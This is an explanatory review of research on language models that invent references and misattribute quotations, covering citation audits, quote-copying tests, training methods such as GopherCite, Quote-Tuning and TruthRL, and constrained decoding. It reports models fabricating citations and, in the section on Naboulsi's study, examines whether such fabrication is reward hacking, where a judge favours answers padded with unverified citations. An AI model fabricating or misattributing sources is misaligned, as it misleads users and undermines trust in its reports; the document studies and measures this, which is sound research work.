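At most 2.7% of the models' references fell outside the requested years, so software that checked only the dates would have passed nearly every invented paper. A model cannot recall papers that appeared after its training, and those published shortly before have had little time to be cited elsewhere. Chatbots are therefore worst at recalling the references people need when catching up on new research.

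A survey request, by contrast, helped Claude Sonnet and hurt the small models. The researchers suggest that Claude could recall enough real references for a survey. A small model that runs out invents the rest.

### What Naser's audit counted

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models, mostly small or mid-range, on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, medicine and AI. The 69,557 references had an overall failure rate of 41.7%, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. Haiku 4.5 had a higher failure rate than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%), while GPT-5-mini had a much lower one than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%).

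Naser also compared two prompt wordings and found that 74.1% of the references failed when the prompt asked for recent advances, against 55.0% when it asked for the most important papers on a topic. The higher rate for recent advances agrees with the other studies, but the two rates cannot average to the overall rate of 41.7%, because both are above it. Naser does not say how many references each rate is based on.

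The prompts in the appendix suggest an explanation. Naser asked the models to list at least eight papers from memory, and also gave them lists of real papers and told them to choose five. The design implies 606 prompts of each kind per model. A model that followed both instructions would produce about 4,850 references from memory and 3,030 from the lists, or 7,880 in all. Six of the ten models produced between 7,745 and 8,952.

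The total therefore seems to include papers that the models only had to copy. If about 60% of the references came from memory and 65% of those failed, while the rest were nearly all real, the overall rate would be 39%, close to what Naser found. This cannot fully explain the result, because the statistical test Naser reports for the two wordings would fit only about 23,000 references. Those rates may also count repeated references only once.

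If this reading is right, the overall rates understate how often the models failed from memory, and the ranking is doubtful. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references. If it had chosen five papers from every list, about 500 of those references would have come from memory. Its failure rate of 11.4% may be low more because it copied and gave few references of its own than because it recalled sources well. In Xu and colleagues' test, which allowed neither copying nor giving few references, the larger GPT-5 failed about half the time.

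Naser reports that the models gave no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request any, and concludes that requesting references causes models to invent them. But those prompts told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, so the result shows that models follow such an instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a user asks about a topic without mentioning sources, as most users presumably do.

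### Agreement as a filter

Naser's most practical finding is that a title was more likely to be real when more than one model gave it. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Repeating a prompt to the same model worked nearly as well. Titles that appeared in only one of three attempts were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two.

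The supplied lists may have inflated these results, because models choosing from the same list of real papers will often agree, and the papers they agree on will exist. Xu and colleagues offer cleaner support because their models had no lists. They scored how often each model repeated itself, from 0 for never to 1 for always. GPT-5 scored 0.51 on its real references and 0.04 on its invented ones.

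For DeepSeek the scores were 0.58 and 0.23, so filtering by repetition would let through more of its invented references. GPT-4's invented textbook by Hillier and Lieberman is the kind of reference that would pass, because its authors stayed the same in every session. Famous papers are also more likely to pass the filters. In Naser's audit, the typical confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in those fields have 50 to 100. A researcher who kept only the references that several models agreed on would have mostly real papers, but probably ones that specialists already know.

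### Copying from a page in view

For *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University gave 14 models sections of four American medical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions, which another model had written from the guidelines. They had to support every claim with a short, exact quote and the name of its section. All the models received the same sections, so differences in searching could not affect the results.

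Software then looked for each quote in the section cited. It ignored differences in capital letters, symbols and formatting, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle. A language model judged whether the quotes supported every detail of the claim, and it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. Seven of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Quotes that match the source | Claims with a matching quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes |
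|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models copied at least 94% of their quotes correctly. The other three were small models. Only 44.8% of Haiku 4.5's quotes matched the source character for character, and another 23.9% matched once the software ignored formatting.

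All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotes matched the source text exactly, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks. The quote included the aspirin recommendation and the dose, but not the 12-week starting point.

Most of the missing details were elsewhere in the guidelines. When a language model searched all the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Opus 5 had usually quoted too little of the guideline to support its claim. It was fair to credit the guideline, but a doctor who read only the quote could not have checked the advice. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to quote support for every point. It improved support for most models but hardly changed how accurately they copied.

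A low match rate can hide very different faults, from a missing hyphen to an invented sentence. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, separated them. They took 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary service and gave six models up to ten research articles for each. The models had to support each claim with excerpts. Software searched for the excerpts in the articles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted those it could not find into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. Subtracting the published rates from one another gives this split:

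| Model | Excerpts | Found in the source | Formatting differs | Paraphrased | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,106 | 94.9% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,478 | 93.6% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,983 | 88.6% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,378 | 87.8% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,590 | 86.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2,118 | 55.5% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

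For every model, paraphrase was more common than fabrication. A faithful paraphrase of a drug trial may be acceptable to a vet, but in a newspaper the same paraphrase between quotation marks is an altered quote, like the one Perplexity attributed to Sharon Graham. Counting paraphrases as errors raises GPT-5.4's error rate from 0.7% to 3.5%. The model gave about 52 excerpts per answer, so a typical answer would contain nearly two that a newspaper could not print as quotes.

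That helps reconcile these results with the EBU's finding of significant quote errors in 12% of assistants' answers with quotes. The EBU counted answers, which can each contain many quotes, and its journalists did not tell the assistants to copy exactly.

Neither copying test checked who said the quoted words. Guidelines and research articles are mostly written in the voice of a single author or group, whereas a news story may quote a minister, her opponent and a union leader in successive paragraphs. ChatGPT quoted "balanced and fair" accurately but attributed the words to the wrong politician, and both tests would have passed that quote. Berman and colleagues' version with the author in the prompt comes closer to testing attribution, but it placed each quotation beside its author's name.

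### Deciding that something does not exist

Researchers can easily catch an invented quote in a copying test because they can search the whole source for it. To prove that a work cited from memory is invented, they would have to show that it is absent from everything ever published. They check large databases instead, and the criteria for counting a work as invented differ from study to study.

| Study | When it counts an item as invented | What its own checks found |
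|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No title in the databases or on the web is more than 90% similar | Of 400 rejected references from models, 392 were rightly rejected |
| Naser | A score for title, authors and year is below 80 out of 100 | Of 75 references scoring 65 to 79, 71 were real, as were 8 of 75 with lower scores |
| *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* | A similar score is below 60; from 60 to 85 the reference is "unresolved" | Of 33 rejected references, 29 were invented, as were 16 of 35 unresolved ones |
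| Kartáč and colleagues | The excerpt is not in the source, and a model judges that it is not a paraphrase | The "fabricated" label was right 89% of the time and caught 84% of the real cases |

Naser's threshold affects the results most. Of the references counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored from 65 to 79. If the checks are representative, about 60% of the supposed inventions are real works, many with garbled details. Accepting scores of 65 and above cuts the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, with a range of 9.3% to 23.8% across models.

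A rule can also work well in one setting and badly in another. Xu and colleagues' rule was right about 98% of the model-generated references it rejected. They then applied it to 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and found that only 739 were invalid, while 1,301 were real works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources.

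The rule was no less accurate than before. About half of the models' references were invented, so most of those it rejected were fake. But almost all published references are real, and a rule that wrongly flags one real reference in a thousand will produce about 2,200 false alarms among 2.2 million. A journal that rejected papers because of such a flag would mostly punish honest authors.

Some of the 739 had nothing to do with chatbots. Sixteen papers cited a real study, AugMix, under a wrong title that Xu and colleagues traced to the citation button of a website for reviewing papers. The share of papers with an invalid reference was already between 0.76% and 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, and it rose to 1.61% in 2025.

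The rules can also let false references pass. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so a real paper credited to the wrong scientists passes. Naser gives the title 60 points, the authors 20 and the year 20, so a correct title and year reach the threshold of 80 even if every author is wrong. In the earlier count from computing education, more than half of the invented references had real titles but wrong authors, and these large audits could miss most references of that kind.

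Asking a model to judge whether references are valid is no substitute for checking them. Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and the models judged 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better in the small pilot, catching all ten planted references, but those may have been easier to recognise.

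### A test of ordinary use

None of these studies measured how often a current assistant with search adds a false attribution unprompted when answering an ordinary question. AttriBench excluded search. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references, while references were forbidden in Naser's control group. The copying tests supplied the sources and told the models to quote. The EBU's review came closest, but it told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster, and the assistants it tested are now old.

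A better test would start with a random sample of real requests, collected with users' consent and without personal details. Most of these requests would not mention sources. Researchers would put each request to the current assistants with their normal settings, leaving search and reasoning on, and save every page the assistant opened. With 2,000 answers and a true rate of 5%, the estimate would be accurate to within about one percentage point.

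Reviewers would then list every attribution in each answer, including links and phrases such as "according to". For each one, they would check whether the source exists, whether any quoted words appear in it, and whether the named person said them. Software could compare quotes with the saved pages in seconds, but people would have to confirm who said them and search for anything the assistant had supplied from memory. The reviewers should also check some attributions already known to be true, without being told which, to measure how often they wrongly flag true ones.

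Running each request two more times, once without search and once with the right article supplied, would help to find the cause of the errors. If an attribution is wrong without search but right with search, that suggests the assistant's memory is at fault. If the assistant is right only when given the article, the fault is in the search. If it is wrong even with the article, the fault is in how it copies words or attributes them.

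The results should include the share of answers that name no source, because an assistant could otherwise improve its score by dropping every name. They should also list unresolved cases separately, since some attributions, such as a remark from an old radio interview, may be impossible to confirm or rule out. If reviewers found false attributions in 100 of the 2,000 answers and could not settle 60 others, the rate should be reported as a range from 5% to 8%.

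## Training models to quote, cite or decline

If models copy from a page much better than they recall who said something, developers could prevent many false attributions by training them to quote more and to decline when they have nothing to quote. Developers could also try to train models to remember facts together with their sources. Researchers have tested all of these approaches since 2022, though mostly on models far smaller than those behind public chatbots.

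### GopherCite

Eight months before ChatGPT appeared, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with quotes. The model received pages from a Google search, then produced a short claim, the title of one page and a passage from that page (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*).

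No good collection of answers with supporting quotes existed, so the team showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands more. Paid raters kept an answer if it was a plausible reply and its quote convinced them it was true. After a short round of training on about 5,000 of these answers, the model copied its quotes exactly about 75% of the time. The team could guarantee exact quotes by restricting the model to text from the page when it generated a quote.

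To teach the model to choose convincing quotes, the team had raters compare 33,242 pairs of answers. The team then trained a smaller *reward model* to score answers by predicting which ones raters would prefer. It used the scores for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The team also tried generating up to 64 answers to a question and showing only the one with the highest score.

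Raters judged 80% of the best version's answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, compared with 50% without the reward model. On harder questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the figures were 67% and 36%. Each test had fewer than 125 questions, so the margins of error are about seven percentage points.

GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a chosen threshold. With the threshold set so that it declined 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% on the short questions and 80% on the harder ones. This is what happens to 100 questions of each kind:

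| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, answering all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short questions, declining 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Harder questions, answering all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Harder questions, declining 30% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On the short questions, declining removes 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On the harder questions, it removes 19 bad answers and 11 good ones, which lowers that threshold to about 0.6.

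A claim can be false even when the quote supporting it is real. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Menick and colleagues also warn that a model can pick a quote that misrepresents the evidence as a whole.

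The method does not check who is speaking either. GopherCite credits a quote to a page, and the reward model received only the quoted passage, not the full page. If an answer credited a minister with a union leader's words from the same news article, the reward model would often have lacked the information to detect the error.

### Asking for Wikipedia's words

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tried to get models to quote more without any additional training by adding an instruction to each question, such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". The models had no search tool, but the researchers hoped the models had memorised much of Wikipedia and would invent less if they repeated more of it.

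To measure the effect, Weller and colleagues created the QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision:

QUIP-Score = 25-character strings in the answer that also occur in the trusted corpus ÷ all 25-character strings in the answer

An answer of 100 characters contains 76 overlapping strings of 25 characters each. If 38 of them also occur somewhere in Wikipedia, the score is 50%. A compact index of the corpus makes each lookup very fast. Whole Wikipedia articles scored 99.9%, while documents sampled from a large mixed collection scored about 17%, so a score that low can come from common phrases alone.

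The instruction raised ChatGPT's score on one set of factual questions from 32.8% to 37.0%. Asking for information from Reddit instead lowered it to 26.5%, which suggests the model was responding to the named source and not just to a longer prompt. Relative gains in the other models ranged from 5% to 105%, but the smallest models gained nothing.

Weller and colleagues also checked 200 answers by hand. Of those scoring below 25%, a fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 6% of those scoring above 75%. This is only a correlation, and the models also quoted more on popular subjects, which they probably knew better. A higher score did not guarantee a right answer. Asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires, one model answered wrongly both without the instruction ("Only you can see me") and with it ("Only you can remember"). The explanation that came with the second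 answer used more of Wikipedia's wording.

### Quote-Tuning

Several of the same researchers then used the QUIP-Score to train models in *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024). Their method, Quote-Tuning, needs no human raters because software can compute the score of any answer.

The model generates several answers to each question. Software then looks for two answers of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more than the other. Without the length rule, the model would also learn to produce answers of whatever length happened to go with more quoting. If several pairs qualify, the software keeps the one with the highest average score, and if none does, it discards the question.

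In this example with invented numbers, a model gives these four answers to a question about basketball. A pair of answers qualifies if their scores differ by more than 10 points and their lengths by less than 10%.

| Answer | QUIP-Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 118 |
| B | 52% | 112 |
| C | 35% | 115 |
| D | 30% | 160 |

A and B are too close in score to pair, as are C and D, and D is too long to pair with A or B. The remaining pairs are A and C, which average 48%, and B and C, which average 43.5%. The software keeps the pair with the higher average, with A as the preferred answer and C as the rejected one.

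Training on the pairs uses *direct preference optimization*, which minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of A) − log(new ÷ old probability of C)])

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds. Before training, the new and old probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of C, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1. The loss falls whenever the probability of A rises relative to that of C, regardless of the content of either answer.

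Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Quote-Tuning raised the score of a Llama 2 chatbot with 7 billion parameters from 34.9% to 54.5%, while the "According to" instruction raised it only to 36.2%. The chatbot also did somewhat better on the questions about common misconceptions, and lost less than two points on each of four tests of general ability. The original chatbot said LeBron James had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, but after Quote-Tuning it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won six.

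None of this teaches the model to name the right speaker. Suppose a model writes "Zelensky said:" and an opening quotation mark before a real 150-character statement that appears in Wikipedia but was made by somebody else. The passage has 166 characters and 142 strings. Only the 16 strings that include part of the introduction can fail to match, so the score is at least 126 ÷ 142, or 89%. An accurate paraphrase credited to the right person could easily score below 40%. If those were the two answers in a pair, Quote-Tuning would reward the false attribution.

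The score does not require quotation marks either. Much of the text the tuned model copies from Wikipedia appears in the middle of its own sentences, with nothing to show where the copying begins or ends. The EBU's toolkit for news answers counts unmarked copying as an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could later attach a source to each copied passage, which would at least show readers what to check. They also note that the score treats many short matches the same as a few long ones, although a long quote is more useful.

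### Learning a fact with its source

Khalifa and colleagues used source-aware training to teach a model to cite documents from memory. They first train the model on documents with identifiers attached, then train it to cite those documents when answering questions. The training questions cover only half of the documents, so questions about the other half test whether the model has learned to cite in general.

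When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model could not cite documents outside the practice set, probably because it had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document rather than with any single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers.

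Repeating the identifier within each document lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that used less compute was to put the identifier only at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. Both methods also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

The experiment was small and artificial. The model had 1.1 billion parameters. Each fact about the fictitious people appeared in exactly one document, whereas a well-known quotation appears in thousands of places, many of which credit it to the wrong person.

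Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and ordinary web pages, plus a set of new documents that no model had seen. They used titles as identifiers, but adding the title to each passage, as in the earlier method, hardly worked on this material. Their remedy, Active Indexing, trains the model to go from titles to facts and from facts to titles. For the first, another model writes questions that name a document and ask what it contains. For the second, it writes answers that combine facts from several documents and cite the title behind each one.

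For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of citations that were right changed as follows:

| Documents | Title added to each passage | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| New documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

A further test, on the new documents alone, suggests that practice matters because a model can memorise a document's title without being able to use it as a source. When given a document's full text, the model named the title 27.0% of the time, which rose to 74.6% after the documents were repeated with their titles. But when it had to name the title behind its own answer to a question, the same repetition lowered its accuracy from 7.8% to 6.0%. With Active Indexing, the model scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

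In both projects, decoding allowed the models to cite only identifiers that existed, so they could not invent a source. Their errors were real documents cited for the wrong facts. On the scientific papers, two thirds of the citations did not match the expected paper, although some of the cited papers may also have supported the answer. A citation that credits a scientist with somebody else's finding is still a false attribution, and checking that the paper exists will not catch it.

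Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which answered far more accurately than their models but cited no scientific papers or web pages correctly. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1 because the researchers could not restrict it to the known titles, and a language model had written the titles for web pages that lacked good ones.

Neither method has been shown to work at the scale of a deployed chatbot. Huang and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters, and their documents totaled 390 million tokens. Active Indexing added 2.75 billion tokens of generated practice text, seven times as much as the documents. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so giving all of that text the same treatment would multiply the already enormous cost of training. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the treatment to sources that developers know to be reliable. Citations improved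 with model size and were still improving with 16 times as much practice text as original text, which gives some grounds for optimism. But only about a third of the citations were correct, so the method is not ready to replace search.

Developers could instead leave the model unchanged and trace its answers afterwards. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained separate software to find the training document behind an answer. It placed a correct document among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time. They too used small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and made-up articles.

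### Making "I don't know" worth more than a guess

A model with no source to recall or copy should decline to name one. Kalai and colleagues argued that scoring which gives nothing for "I don't know" teaches models to guess instead. Under a general scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *λ* points and declining earns *a* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering pays when

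*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) > *a*, or *p* > (*λ* + *a*) ÷ (1 + *λ*)

With a penalty of 1 point and nothing for declining, the threshold is 50%.

The rule would greatly change some results. GPT-5.1 was among the best models at identifying who wrote or said Berman and colleagues' quotations when scored only on right answers. But it gave so many wrong names that, with a penalty of 1 point for each, it would score −33.6 per 100 questions, which is worse than never naming anyone.

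Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with such a rule, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other copies with a two-way reward, which gave −1 for anything except a right answer. The training method compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Declining scores higher than a wrong answer under the three-way reward, so training favours it, but the two score the same under the two-way reward, so training doesn't favour either one.

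These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| **From memory** | | | |
| Before this training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
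| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Kalai and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of scoring, but this experiment does, at least for small models. When answering from memory, models trained with the two-way reward stopped declining to answer. Their share of wrong answers rose by almost 13 points, and their share of right answers rose by less than 3. Because of that small gain, this version would still rank first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

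The drawbacks of the three-way reward depend heavily on how much knowledge the model has available. With documents to read, the model's rate of right answers was 3.7 points lower than with the two-way reward, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. When answering from memory, it declined almost half the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had less knowledge to draw on, declined about two thirds. Users may not accept a chatbot that says "I don't know" so often, even when it would otherwise be wrong.

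Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. The formula gives the confidence at which answering pays in each case:

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. Raising it to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1. The best setting therefore depends on the use. A newspaper's research tool should probably use 0.5, because one invented quote can do more harm than several unanswered questions.

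Training a model on examples of declining, without rewarding right answers, can make it decline questions it could have answered. In one of the comparison methods, R-Tuning, the researchers found questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts and trained it to answer those with "I don't know". The trained model declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model solved 83% of them. The model with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

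These questions all ask for facts, not quotations or references, and the reward might work less well for attribution. A chatbot can avoid the penalty for a wrong date only by not answering, which the user will notice. With a wrong source, it can avoid the penalty by stating the claim without naming anyone, and many users will not notice the omission. A reward for accurate attribution therefore has to penalize missing credit too, or it will encourage chatbots to leave sources out.

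### Rewards that check the citation

Newer projects base part of the reward on citations. They train agents that search before answering, so software can compare each citation with what the agent found.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes such a reward for long research reports. One part is the share of cited identifiers that belong to a snippet the agent retrieved. If a report cites ten identifiers and two match no retrieved snippet, this part is 0.8. For the other part, a language model judges whether the cited snippets support each claim, with 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 point if it needs none and 0 if it does. Omitting a needed citation therefore scores the same as citing a source that gives no support, which discourages the agent from leaving citations out.

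That equality recreates the incentive to guess. A claim that needs a source scores zero without one, so an agent loses nothing on this measure by attaching a doubtful citation. The reward also includes a measure of citation precision, which should penalise irrelevant citations. Whether the reward favours guessing overall depends on how these measures combine in a given report.

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to review scientific papers and another to write the authors' replies. Invented references are especially unfair in a review because authors may have to answer for ignoring work that does not exist. The agents search an index of 593,092 computer science papers, and the reward checks their citations against the log of those searches. Su and colleagues report a significant improvement in citation accuracy. Such a check would also reject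 a real paper that the agent remembered but had not looked up, which is a reasonable trade-off given how poorly models recall references.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) covers the narrower task of finding the paper that a passage cites. A model with 4 billion parameters may take five actions, such as searching or reading a result, and must then choose a paper it has retrieved. It makes eight attempts at each training passage, and the reward depends only on whether its final choice is right. Every paper it can choose has a record in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research, so the model cannot name a nonexistent paper, but it can still choose the wrong one. The reward is based on the original author's citation, although another paper might support the passage just as well and some authors cite the wrong work.

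These rewards address invented references far more directly than a general reward for true answers. They suit tasks with a searchable index and one identifiable document behind each claim. None of them checks whether the person named said the words in quotation marks. For news articles, a reward could check this if the training data marked the speaker of every quote. Software would match the words, then compare the names. A quote with the right words but the wrong speaker, such as "balanced and fair" credited to Zelensky, would lose points.

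### Does later training make models invent sources?

Training could make false attribution worse if developers reward answers for looking well sourced without checking the sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it was supposed to measure. The main analysis used twelve openly available model versions, from base models to finished chatbots, and 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and methods before running the models.

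The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. A request for a longer answer did not fully account for this difference. Telling the models that they could decline barely helped, because they almost never declined.

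Naboulsi then built a simple judge that compared answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It chose the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. The votes on *Search Arena* suggest that a human rater in a hurry might make the same choice.

The evidence fits reward hacking but does not prove it. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where models had the strongest incentive to invent a citation, and it was not. A simpler explanation is that the trained models follow instructions. A base model asked for sources may continue the text without giving any, whereas a chatbot supplies them, real or not. Chen and colleagues' results also support this explanation. A base model and its chatbot version recalled authors about equally badly when both had to give references,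 so the extra training may mainly change how often a model tries to give them.

To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training, as Wei and colleagues did for factual questions. They could reward one copy of a model for the number of sources it gives and another for sources that a lookup confirms, while teaching both to follow instructions equally well. If the first copy invented many more references when users asked for sources, the reward would be the cause.

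## Decoding and checking: making invented quotes impossible or visible

Training can make false attributions less common but does not rule them out. Software outside the model can set firmer limits. While the model generates a quotation, software can block every token that departs from a trusted text, or insert the words itself. Once the answer is complete, software can look up the cited sources and correct or delete those it cannot find.

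### Blocking tokens that the source does not contain

*Constrained decoding* restricts which token a model can generate next. Software searches a collection of trusted documents for the string generated so far, lists every token that follows it there, and gives all other tokens a probability of zero.

Suppose the collection holds two articles. One contains Sharon Graham's remark that "our members can't afford to have savage pay cuts". In the other, made up for this example, a teachers' leader says "our members can't afford to have any more delays". The model has generated an opening quotation mark and the words that the two remarks share. With made-up probabilities, the next step looks like this:

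| Next word | Probability before masking | Follows these words in the collection? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| drastic | 50% | No | 0% |
| savage | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| any | 10% | Yes | 25% |
| such | 10% | No | 0% |

Without masking, the most probable result is an altered quote. Masking rules out "drastic" and scales up the probabilities of the remaining words proportionally so that they sum to one. But one time in four, decoding will pick "any" and continue with "more delays". If the sentence began "Graham said", it would then falsely attribute real words to Graham.

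Every quotation is therefore guaranteed to appear somewhere in the collection, but the model can still name the wrong speaker or start and stop the quotation in the wrong place. For example, a constrained model can extract "the deal was fair" from "I never said the deal was fair". *1-PAGER* (2023) describes a tighter version for search, in which each phrase the model generates narrows the set of documents that the next phrase may come from. If only Graham's article were left in the set, "savage" would be the only word allowed.

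The software has to repeat the lookup at every token, so it must be fast. Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Search Engines*, used a compressed index called an FM-index for their system, SEAL. To see how it works, take the text CABAC, where each letter stands for a token and # marks the end. Write out every rotation of the text and sort them alphabetically, with # first:

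| Row | Rotation | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | #CABAC | # | C |
| 2 | ABAC#C | A | C |
| 3 | AC#CAB | A | B |
| 4 | BAC#CA | B | A |
| 5 | C#CABA | C | A |
| 6 | CABAC# | C | # |

Each row is the same text joined in a loop, so its last letter comes just before its first. Two rows begin with A, and they end in C and B, so only C and B come before A in this text. To search for BA, the software moves from the row that ends in B to the row that begins with that same B, and it can extend the string one letter at a time in the same way. Indexing the text in reverse gives the letters that come after a string instead. The index explicitly stores only the first and last columns.

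SEAL's index of 21 million Wikipedia passages took up 8.8 gigabytes, about two thirds of the size of the plain text. The time needed to find a string depends on its length, not on the size of the collection. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses the same type of index for exact searches of internet-scale text.

SEAL, a search engine, generates short strings that must occur in its document collection, such as "earthquakes can be predicted", and returns the documents that contain them. Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that the method could also restrict a model's text to a list of trusted sources, but they did not test this. GopherCite, DeepMind's quoting model, could similarly restrict its quotes to the page it had retrieved.

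In one version of SEAL, masking made little difference. When the researchers turned it off and instead discarded generated strings that did not occur in the collection, the top 100 passages contained the answer to 80.1% of questions, down from 81.1%. SEAL generates many strings for each question, so it has others to use after discarding some, whereas a chatbot that discards its only quotation has none left to show.

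### Where a quotation starts and stops

Masking must also start and stop in the right places. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to find a particular passage in a document and reproduce it exactly. The documents were contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings. On average, the models reproduced 51.9% of the passages exactly. Some errors were wrong tokens in the middle of a passage, and in others the model kept copying past the end. This test is harder than copying any suitable quote, because a passage copied word for word still fails if it runs one sentence too long.

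A strict mask did not help and averaged 51.6%. It scored zero on contracts because the answer had to wrap each clause in formatting that the mask could not handle.

The researchers' own method, CopyGen, replaces the strict mask with a learned one. When the latest tokens match the source, a small trained component decides whether to copy and proposes a length. For each token in the proposed passage, the software computes a margin, which is the model's score for the source's next token minus its score for the best alternative. It adds a learned correction to the margin and keeps copying while the total stays above zero. In one case, the model was copying a random key and generated "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". The margin for the correct token was just below zero, and the correction raised it above zero.

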